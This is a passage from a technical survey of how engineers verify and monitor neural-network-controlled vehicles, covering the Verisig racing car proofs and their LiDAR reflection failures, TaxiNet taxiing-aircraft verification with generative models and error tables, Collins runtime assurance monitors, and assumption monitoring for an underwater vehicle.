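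Brown's remark about Flight 70 points to another difficulty. The team could compare the navigation system's performance with its performance on earlier flights, but those flights had already moved away from the design conditions. A fixed minimum number of tracked features would have been a firmer reference, but the team would have had to apply it to the route before take-off, when they could still choose pebbly ground. A limit applied only in flight would not have been enough, because the helicopter already responded to a loss of features by landing on the same sand.

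Over all 72 flights, the Ingenuity team kept the rotor at or below 2,700 revolutions per minute so that a gust could not push the blade tips past the speed of sound, where their behaviour was hard to predict. NASA (2026) describes how engineers are now raising that limit for future helicopters, testing the wider operating domain before any flight depends on it. They spun new blades in a chamber with a Martian atmosphere, partly lined with sheet metal in case the blades broke, and collected data from 137 runs.

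JPL's own research on assurance for autonomous spacecraft suggests how to make terrain limits equally visible. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, used an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to its evidence, for planning software that JPL was adding to a small satellite already in orbit. They wanted assurance that the software would work correctly "in its operational context". Smith, Feather and Huntsberger (2019), in *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing*, had proposed combining such arguments with high-throughput testing, which is meant to produce highly efficient sets of tests. Neither work deals with Ingenuity, but an assurance case for the helicopter would have had to include evidence that it could land safely on ground without pebbles, and after 69 flights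 that evidence would still have been thin. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop outside JPL, makes the general point that assurance is "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all."

Engineers have made more progress in removing the assumption that the ground is flat than the assumption that it has visible texture. Delaune's slides describe a successor to MAVeN that assumes only that the ground is flat within each small triangle formed by three neighbouring features. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a method that works over ground of any shape, designed for a proposed helicopter that would start navigating by camera as high as 12 km above Mars. Both methods still track visual features. The investigators of Flight 72 recommended navigation systems that can handle terrain with few of them.

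## A verified racing car and its laser sensor

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proved a safety guarantee for a model racing car that steers using a laser sensor. Their proof covered how the car's motion, the neural network that steered it and the distances its sensor would report affect one another over time, an approach called closed-loop verification. When they drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the proof, it crashed often, because some surfaces reflected the laser beams away.

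### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA funded the work through Assured Autonomy, a programme it presented to prospective participants in August 2017, four months after HACMS ended. HACMS had dealt with software written by people, while the new programme dealt with learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. On its programme page, *Assured Autonomy* (a separate document from the workshop report of the same name), DARPA objects that existing assurance methods rest on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is in service. It proposes "continual assurance" instead, in which engineers provisionally establish at design time that the system is safe, then monitor and re-evaluate that finding in operation as the system and its surroundings change.

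Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, called design-time results "conditional evidence" in his launch slides, also titled *Assured Autonomy*. He expected the teams that produced the proofs to tell the teams that built runtime monitors which assumptions to check. Assumptions that nobody could prove in advance would then at least be monitored during operation.

DARPA planned three phases between 2018 and 2022. In DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the agency describes the demonstrations that closed the first:

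- In the air programme, a small Boeing test aircraft steered round an obstacle while taxiing, and stopped when something obscured its camera.
- On land, HRL Laboratories and the US Army gave an off-road vehicle a verified method for telling ground from obstacles in laser data, along with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model.
- At sea, Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map.

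Neema said that important work remained before anyone could use these technologies in the real world, including making them robust to changes in the environment.

### The hallway in equations

In a separate study, *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues used the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car built for student and research competitions. The car can reach 40 mph, but they held the throttle constant, which limited it to about 2.4 m/s. The track was a square of hallways with 90-degree right turns. The hallways were 1.5 m wide, according to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which reuses the set-up.

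The model of the car's motion resembles the one for Alice. It has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v, and the controller chooses the steering angle δ. With a dot for the rate of change and the measured constants filled in, the equations are:

ẋ = v·cos θ

ẏ = v·sin θ

θ̇ = (v/0.45)·tan δ

v̇ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)

The 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres. Ivanov and colleagues left out the small angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, because most verification tools cannot handle the function that describes it. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

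The wheels turn by at most 15°, so the car's tightest circle has a radius of about 1.7 m, more than the width of the hallway. To finish a turn 0.3 m from the far wall of the next hallway, the car must begin about half a metre before the corner. If it begins 0.3 m later, it reaches the wall. The car covers 0.3 m in an eighth of a second and the controller acts every tenth of a second, so the car will crash if the controller detects the corner two steps late.

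The car senses its surroundings only by LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. A full scan has 1,081 rays, spread over 270°. The part of a proof that predicts what the sensors will report in each situation is the observation model. Here it is a piece of geometry. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance d from the car, and a ray makes an angle φ with that perpendicular, the sensor reports

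d / cos φ

Near a corner, a ray can hit any of four walls, so the model has four versions of this formula and selects one by comparing the ray's direction with the directions to the turn's two corners. If no wall is within 5 m, the sensor returns 5 m, because the researchers found their unit unreliable beyond that distance.

When a laser ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the distance the controller receives. With a side wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80° to the perpendicular reads 4.3 m. If the car turns by one degree, so that the angle is 81°, the same ray reads 4.8 m.

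The controller is a neural network that takes in 21 of the rays and outputs a steering angle. Ivanov and colleagues trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. Except in turns, it also lost points for sharp steering. This encouraged smooth driving, which is easier to verify. The researchers trained twelve networks, using two learning algorithms (DDPG and its more stable successor TD3) and two network sizes (64 or 128 neurons in each of two hidden layers).

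They set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the next 7 seconds. That is long enough for the car to take the first corner and get about halfway down the next hallway.

### How Verisig handles a neural network

Tools already existed for computing which states a hybrid system can reach, but they work on differential equations, and a neural network is not one. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to turn one into the other. Each neuron in the car's networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number s, and then outputs tanh(s), a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Now consider g(t) = tanh(t·s), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. It starts at 0, ends at exactly the neuron's output, and on the way obeys a simple equation:

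dg/dt = s·(1 − g²)

A reachability tool can apply this equation to a whole range of inputs at once. For example, if s is between 1 and 2, the output is between 0.76 and 0.96. Verisig, a program built on this idea, turns each layer of the network into one stage of a hybrid system. Each stage runs for one unit of artificial time and passes its results to the next. Verisig then joins the network to the vehicle's equations and passes the combined system to Flow*, an existing reachability tool.

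Flow* computes sets that contain every reachable state and may also contain unreachable ones. If none of these sets comes within 0.3 m of a wall, the property is proved for every starting point. If one does, the car may be in danger or the set may be too large, and the result alone doesn't show which. In an early test of Verisig, a network drove an underpowered car up a hill. Verisig could not prove that the network would reach the required score from one end of the starting range, and the researchers then found a starting point there from which it fell short.

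The excess grows with the size of the starting set, so for the racing car Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20 cm band into slices 0.5 cm wide and verified each one separately. Where that failed, they tried 0.2 cm, then 0.1 cm. They completed the proof for ten of the twelve networks. The slowest took more than six hours per slice on average, for 40 slices. They stopped trying to verify the other two after 10 hours on the thinnest slices. This does not show that those networks were unsafe.

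### Forty rays out of 1,081

Most of the computing time went on the laser rays. Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share at roughly 10%, although their timings show it approaching 20% for the larger networks. Flow* represents the car's position only as a small region. From one side of that region, a ray that passes close to a corner may hit the near wall, while from the other side it may travel on to the far one. The two cases use different formulas, so Verisig has to follow both. Each such ray can double the number of cases, so the difficulty of the task grows exponentially with the number of rays.

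With 41 rays, Verisig could handle only the smaller network. It failed to finish 2 of that network's 100 slices within 24 hours, so the proof for that controller does not cover them. With 61 rays it completed nothing, and it was far from able to handle the full 1,081.

The real car also steered by 21 rays, so this limit did not itself create a mismatch between the car in the proof and the real one. But it made each ray matter more. Five faulty rays are less than half a percent of a full scan, but almost a quarter of these networks' input.

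### Trials on the real car

To check the observation model, Ivanov and colleagues parked the car at known positions and compared its scans with the model's predictions. Excluding reflected rays, more than 90% of the readings were within 5 cm of the predictions. A reflected ray bounces off a shiny surface and does not return, so the sensor reports open space where there is a wall.

They then gave each of the twelve networks ten runs of seven seconds in the real hallway after covering most of the reflective surfaces, and ten more with the surfaces left as they were. Added up by training algorithm and by whether the proof was complete, the numbers of runs without a crash were:

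| Networks | Surfaces covered | Hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proof complete (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG, proof unfinished (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3, proof complete (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to laser faults that they could not eliminate, and conclude that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance" in this setting. The figures support the narrower claim that the model described the covered hallway fairly accurately. They give little evidence of what the proof added, because the two networks without a complete proof did as well as the others. The trials also counted a run as safe if the car didn't touch a wall, whereas the proof guaranteed a distance of 0.3 m from the walls, so a car could violate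 the guarantee in a run that was counted as safe.

In the unmodified hallway, one network with a complete proof crashed in all ten runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that needing thinner slices for verification is a warning sign, because it means the network is more sensitive to small changes in its input. The networks verified with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2 cm slices. But one network in the 0.5 cm group was safe in only 2 of 10 runs. That group also included all six TD3 networks, so the difference may be due more to the training algorithm than to the slice width.

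The researchers looked at scans recorded before crashes and found several rays missing at once. When they removed five rays at random around the turn in simulation, the cars began to crash much as the real ones had. The four networks they plotted were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, and in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs in the real hallway.

They could reproduce the fault but could not train the controller to handle it. They had already varied the starting conditions and added noise to the measurements during training, which are standard ways to prepare a controller for the real world. But such noise shifts a reading slightly, while a reflection can make a wall one metre away look like five metres of open floor. In the preprint of *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had described training and verifying a network that stays safe under these faults as an open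 problem.

### An assumption written as an equation

The assumption that failed was that every laser ray measures the distance to the first wall in its path. The researchers give the full observation model and say they assume a structured environment in which the car's state and the walls determine each ray, so a reader can work out from the formula that it doesn't account for reflections. But they don't list the absence of reflective surfaces as a condition on the hallway until they discuss the experiments, where they explain that they don't know how reflective the surfaces are.

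Like the belief that only the driver can speed up a car's engine, this assumption was written down and was false in a place the model was meant to describe. Read as a contract, the proof guarantees that the car keeps its distance if every ray obeys the formula. A crash in the unmodified hallway satisfies that contract because some rays there do not obey the formula.

Covering the reflective surfaces made the assumption true by changing the environment. A warehouse owner could do the same, but for a vehicle on public roads, the proof has to allow for reflections.

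### Putting the reflections into the proof

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried this with the same car. They kept the old geometry and added a second neural network that predicts, for each position and heading, which of the 21 rays a reflection will spoil. The model replaces those readings with the maximum range. They trained this second network on 115 recorded runs of the real car. They also trained a "denoiser", a network that tries to restore a faulty scan before it reaches the controller.

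With both in place, they verified that one of the TD3 controllers takes the right-hand turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm band. Verisig needed 8,236 slices, which took an average of three hours each. The total was nearly three years of processor time, which they spread over many processors.

The proof now assumes that reflections occur where the fault model predicts them, instead of assuming that there are none, but the evidence for this is limited. Waite and colleagues had so few runs that they trained the model on all of them and kept none for testing. They checked the model by simulating four of the original controllers without the denoiser and comparing how often they crashed. They judged the match good, but for all four controllers, the version of the model used in the proof predicted fewer crashes than happened in the real hallway. In the clearest case, a controller was safe in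 29% of simulated runs but crashed in all ten real ones. If 29% were the true rate, ten crashes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time.

The fault model used in the proof got every ray right in 87% of the recorded scans, while a larger one did so in all of them. The larger model would have been harder to verify, and several sizes were trained partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. In this case, limited computing power made the proof's assumption about the world less accurate.

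The fault model is also specific to one hallway. Waite and colleagues expect engineers to train a new denoiser for each environment, and they left testing on the real car for future work.

### Guarantees with a confidence level

Another approach bounds the error in the perception system's estimates instead of modeling the sensor. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced it with the hill-climbing car. Geng, Waite and colleagues extended it to the racing car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025). Their car uses 21 rays to estimate its heading and its distance from a planned path, and a simple rule steers it fully left or fully right based on those estimates.

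To bound the errors in these estimates, they use conformal prediction. In its basic form, an engineer records the largest error in each of, say, 1,000 runs and sorts them. The largest error in a new run will then be no greater than the 951st smallest of these with a probability of at least 95%. The engineer doesn't need to know what causes the errors, but the new run must be exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that it comes from the same conditions.

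Geng and colleagues divide the hallway into regions, each with its own error limit, because most of the error occurs near the corner and a single limit for the whole track would be too loose. They choose the boundaries with a search algorithm. They give these limits to Verisig, which computes where the car can go if the errors stay within them. In the best case, they used 211 hours of computation to verify that the car keeps at least 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or 5 seconds. In 2,000 simulated test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.4% of the time, against a target of 95%.

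The result is weaker than the 30 cm over 7 seconds that Ivanov and colleagues proved, though the controller and the starting area differ. Its advantage is an allowance for error that comes from data. The weak point is now that data, all of which came from simulation. If somebody parked a metal trolley by the corner, the recorded runs would not represent the car's conditions, and the 95% figure would no longer apply.

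Other researchers try to keep systems safe during operation, or test controllers under faults without trying to prove anything. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* takes one of the 2020 networks and removes three or five of its rays in simulation, to test software that monitors safety as the car drives. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter that allows for uncertainty about a vehicle's state when noise or an attacker has corrupted its measurements. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) uses a simulator for the same type of car. It adds random errors of about 5 cm, delays each scan by 200 milliseconds, and replaces 30% of scans with the previous one. At its usual speed, the 2020 car would travel half a metre during that delay. A controller that copes with these faults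 might still turn too late at a shiny corner, because a reflection makes a few rays wrong by metres rather than making the whole scan slightly wrong or out of date.

The gap that Ivanov and colleagues measured is therefore still open. Neither Waite and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues report driving the real car through the unmodified hallway with a controller whose proof accounts for reflections, and both proofs still use 21 rays.

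## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft and a learned model of its images

The proof for the racing car used a formula for its laser readings, which was wrong wherever a shiny surface reflected a ray away. No such formula exists for the images from an aircraft's camera. Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from these images, so that the aircraft can follow the centreline without a pilot. A proof that the aircraft stays on the pavement therefore needs something else to represent the camera.

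### What the network does

TaxiNet takes in a 360 by 200 pixel colour picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates two errors. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives two limits that the team's industrial partner set. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, because beyond that it has left the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35° of the centreline, because beyond that it is hard to steer back. On 11,108 test images from the same partner, the network's average error was about 1.2 m in position and 7.9° in heading. *Towards Quantification of Assurance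 for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds among the conditions in which autonomous taxiing has to work.

The brightness of a pixel depends on the sun, the clouds, the wetness of the ground, skid marks, worn paint and the camera itself. Some researchers use a much smaller image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, but with 256 levels per pixel, there are still about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Writing down the assumption "the camera sees a runway" would require specifying which of these images look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method exists for describing the range of real-world images mathematically.

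### A second network that produces the pictures

One solution is to learn the missing formula from data. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their generator takes in the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that represent whatever else differs between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

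They trained it on 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one 200 m stretch of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, where a simulated Cessna taxied at 5 m/s. The controller they wanted to verify uses a smaller network than Boeing's, with the 8 by 16 picture as its input. Since the generator's output has the same form, Katz and colleagues could join the two networks into one. The joined network has four inputs (position, heading and the two random numbers) instead of 128, and its output determines the steering angle φ:

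φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

Here p and θ are the controller's estimates of position in metres and heading in degrees. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can output, for any state in the cell and any permitted random numbers.
3. From these angles and the equations of motion, work out every cell that the aircraft might be in next.
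4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edges, 10 m either side of the centre, as unsafe. Then keep marking any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, until no more qualify.

As with the racing car, the calculation may include too much but never too little, so an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. The result for a marked cell is inconclusive. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. For example, an aircraft 9 m right of centre and pointing 25° to the right would drift about 1.5 m further before it was parallel to the runway, even if it kept turning at the rate this controller first orders. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft that starts within 10° of the runway's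 direction reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The guarantee applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. This excludes most or all of its training pictures, because a network is unlikely to reproduce 128 brightness values exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore calculated the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can make, on a scale where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1. This check revealed that one version of the generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. In the version they used, the worst match differed from its training picture by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

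This check covers only existing pictures, so it cannot show how well the generator would perform in rain or with a low sun. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A close match is also not enough, because the controller may respond differently to two nearly identical pictures. *GUARDIAN*, the 2026 safety filter, includes a similar taxiing problem in which small, deliberately chosen changes to the network's input steer an unprotected aircraft out of its safe area.

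During the work, Katz and colleagues also restricted their generator's two random inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because it often produced flawed images when the inputs were close to their limits of −1 and 1. The restriction hardly changed how well the generated images matched the training images. But because the two inputs have no physical meaning, nobody can say which runway conditions the restriction removed from the proof.

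### Making the generated pictures more faithful

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list the simplifications that made the proof by Katz and colleagues feasible, including shrinking the images from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Both changes made the images in the proof less like those from a real camera.

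Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the GAN with a network that they call a world model, a term that later work on guaranteed safe AI uses more broadly. Its extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, and each has a stated range. The proof then covers a definite set of conditions that a reader can inspect. They compared its pictures with simulator images that none of the networks had trained on:

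| Source of taxiing pictures | Parameters | Root mean square error | Structural similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator of Katz and colleagues | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Smaller generator used in their proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

Akinwande and colleagues also tested their proof method on a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. Cai and colleagues had built a GAN for this problem but could not settle 38% of the 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 in 1,043 hours of GPU computation, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. But this result used a GAN whose pictures score only 0.449 for structural similarity. They have also built a more faithful model, whose colour pictures score 0.823, but have so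 far settled a little over 80% of the cells with it.

To get that far, they also replaced the car's perception network with one that is easier to analyse. Within 10 hours of computation, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original, which estimates distances more than twice as accurately. The proof therefore applies to a car with less accurate perception than the one it represents. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and all their images come from simulators.

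### A table of the network's mistakes

The generator is needed only because the proof analyses what the network does with each picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this by treating the camera and TaxiNet as a single unit and recording how often it is right. They divide the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. For each true class, they count how many of the 11,108 pictures led TaxiNet to each estimate. For the heading, the result is:

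| True heading | Pictures | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They then build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the probabilities in the table, the controller steers accordingly, and the aircraft moves to a new class. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, calculates the probability that the aircraft breaks one of its limits within a given number of steps. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, regardless of the network's size.

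The table shows how an error can build up. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, TaxiNet misclassifies it as pointing left in 30% of pictures, so the controller turns it right. The aircraft is then on the right and pointing right, a heading that TaxiNet misclassifies almost half the time. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives about a 2.6% chance that the aircraft breaks a limit within its first three steps. The model is coarse, since one turn moves the aircraft into the next class. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

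One such comparison is with a runtime guard built from rules that the researchers had extracted from TaxiNet in earlier work. The rules link patterns of activity inside the network to errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If a picture triggers one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops taking pictures. The guard rejected 17.9% of the test pictures. Accuracy on the rest was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% without the guard. With the guard, the chance of breaking a limit in the first three steps falls to about 1.2%.

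Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this analysis applies to other pictures only if the test pictures are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and those conditions do not change. The independence assumption also matters for the guard. The model treats each new picture as an independent draw, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In reality, the next picture comes from almost the same place in the same light, so whatever spoiled the last one will probably spoil it too.

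They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures, but these do not help if the pictures come from the wrong conditions. The calculation was also so slow that it could cover only a very short run within two hours.

Part of the assumption can be checked by collecting pictures in new conditions and making the table again. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for light. TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a table that mixes the two describes neither. They make a separate table for each condition and calculate two things from it: b, the probability of an error from each starting state, and A, the probabilities of ending in each of the other states without an error. If the aircraft passes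 through one condition and then another, the probability of an error from each starting state is

b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can either fail in the first condition or survive it and fail in the second. Watson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error probability that holds for any order of conditions, so nobody has to predict when a cloud will pass. The analysis still assumes that an expert can list every relevant condition and supply representative pictures of each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the result does not apply to a wet taxiway that reflects the sun.

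### Working out what the network must get right

A proof can also leave the camera and the network out altogether. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues start from the controller and the aircraft and calculate what estimates they need in order to stay safe. The result is an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption a program has written. The program works in four steps:

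1. It combines models of the controller and the aircraft with the safety limits, and lets the network's estimates take any value at all.
2. It marks every state from which the aircraft could break a limit whatever the network estimated next.
3. It groups together the states that an observer could not tell apart, and marks a whole group if any state in it is marked.
4. It removes the marked groups. The sequences of estimates that are still possible make up the assumption.

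Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this is the weakest possible assumption. When the program can observe both the true states and the estimates, the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy the assumption.

The assumption often tolerates mistakes. In their simplest version, which has three position classes, suppose that the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and pointing more than 11.7° to the right. The controller must now turn left, and three estimates make it do so:

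- right of centre and pointing right, which is correct
- right of centre and pointing straight
- near the centre and pointing right

The network may therefore be wrong here about the position or the heading, but not both. An engineer can test this condition on any picture for which the true position is known. According to the published error rates, TaxiNet meets it in about 74% of such pictures.

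Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because this would again require a mathematical description of the images, so engineers can only test it in advance. They propose using the assumption as a runtime monitor that checks the estimates and stops the aircraft at the first one that is not allowed. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position during operation, so they derive a second, stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. With three position classes, this version has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 classes, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and takes about 80 seconds to calculate.

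This result needs no assumption about the images, so it holds whether a strange estimate came from darkness, snow or an attacker. The monitor does not need the true position as an input because the model of the aircraft is exact. The aircraft starts on the centreline and each command moves it to one particular new state, so the monitor can compute its position from the sequence of commands. If a gust of wind or a patch of ice moved the aircraft differently, the monitor would have the wrong position and might allow an estimate that leads off the taxiway. The result replaces an untestable assumption about images with one about the aircraft's motion, which engineers can measure much more easily.

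The monitor's drawback is that it interrupts taxiing. When Păsăreanu and colleagues combined it with the table of TaxiNet's errors, they confirmed using PRISM that the aircraft never broke a limit. But the probability that the monitor had stopped the aircraft approached 1 as the run grew longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates they publish for the three-class version, the monitor would stop the aircraft at the second picture in about 8% of runs. If the test pictures are not representative, the aircraft will stop more or less often than predicted, but the monitor's guarantee is unaffected.

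Later work tries to interfere with the controller less drastically. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, the method Geng and colleagues applied to the racing car, to build a shield that blocks a simulated taxiing aircraft's unsafe actions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds a shield from a model whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

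### Monitors that can halt the aircraft

Stopping when an estimate is bad is a simple form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted component supervises an untrusted one and takes over when necessary. Collins Aerospace, which by then included Rockwell Collins, designed a fuller version for taxiing under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The company says its partners were Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota.

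Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, motivates runtime assurance with the rules for aviation software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers must show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They normally do this by tracing the code back to the requirements, but a neural network's code cannot be traced in this way. Cofer therefore accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and designs the system around it so that this behavior cannot affect safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying such controllers.

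In the Collins design, the neural network guides the aircraft while three monitors estimate its distance from the centreline by conventional means:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor looks for the painted centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
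- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best recent estimate. It is used only when neither of the others is available.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, and helps the aircraft resume after an interruption. One component selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and another chooses one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The engineers generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness, and used AGREE, the tool from the HACMS programme, to check the contracts between the parts.

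The decision depends on where the aircraft would come to rest as well as where it is now. If it is moving at 5 m/s, points 10° away from the centreline and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 6.25 m to stop and drifts another 1.1 m sideways. At half the speed, the drift is under 30 cm. Slowing down therefore leaves more room and gives the network time to correct its estimate, which can help avoid an unnecessary stop. Such stops are a problem on a runway, and avoiding them is one of the design's stated goals.

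The monitors replace the assumption about images with several others. If uncorrected, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s in the GPS monitor becomes a position error of 6 m in a minute, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² in the inertial monitor becomes one of 4.5 m in 30 seconds. The computer vision monitor needs a visible line and accurate camera calibration, and glare that causes errors in the network may also cause errors in this monitor. Choosing between monitors assumes that each one's confidence accurately reflects its error. The halt command relies on a braking profile that may not hold on a wet surface.

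Engineers can examine each of these assumptions separately, with instruments they have used for decades, which is an advantage over an assumption about every possible picture. Cofer himself raises the main doubt about the approach, which is that it helps only if engineers can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can do this for following a painted line, but it would be harder for a task that nobody knows how to do without a neural network.

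To test the design, the Collins team deliberately trained poor networks. One learned only from morning pictures and had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon pictures and had to work at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors slowed or halted the aircraft when its predicted position became unsafe. Cofer presents these as single demonstrations and does not count how often the system succeeded or stopped unnecessarily. Both demonstrations tested a fault in the network while the monitors had good data. A run with a drifting GPS signal and a faded centreline would have tested the monitors' own assumptions.

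The approach has since been flown for a different task, collision avoidance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer and others of a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance. In Cofer's slides, the guarantee that the aircraft will keep the required separation holds only "given assumptions about traffic behavior", the same kind of assumption that the proofs about ACAS X needed.

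## An underwater vehicle that monitors its own assumptions

The monitors on the taxiing aircraft check whether it is about to leave the pavement, but a monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, some of whom had worked on the racing car, built such monitors for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and inspects it for cracks. The vehicle comes from a challenge problem in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. They tested the monitors in simulation.

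### Checking an assumption during operation

Assume-guarantee contracts let engineers verify a component before they know where it will run. As Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out, this means that nobody can discharge an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed, which happens only at deployment. They propose to verify the guarantee in advance and monitor the assumption in operation. The component's specification then becomes

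(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

The extended contract also requires an alarm whenever the surroundings violate A. A vehicle that hits an obstacle on a slippery road therefore satisfies this contract only if it raised the alarm.

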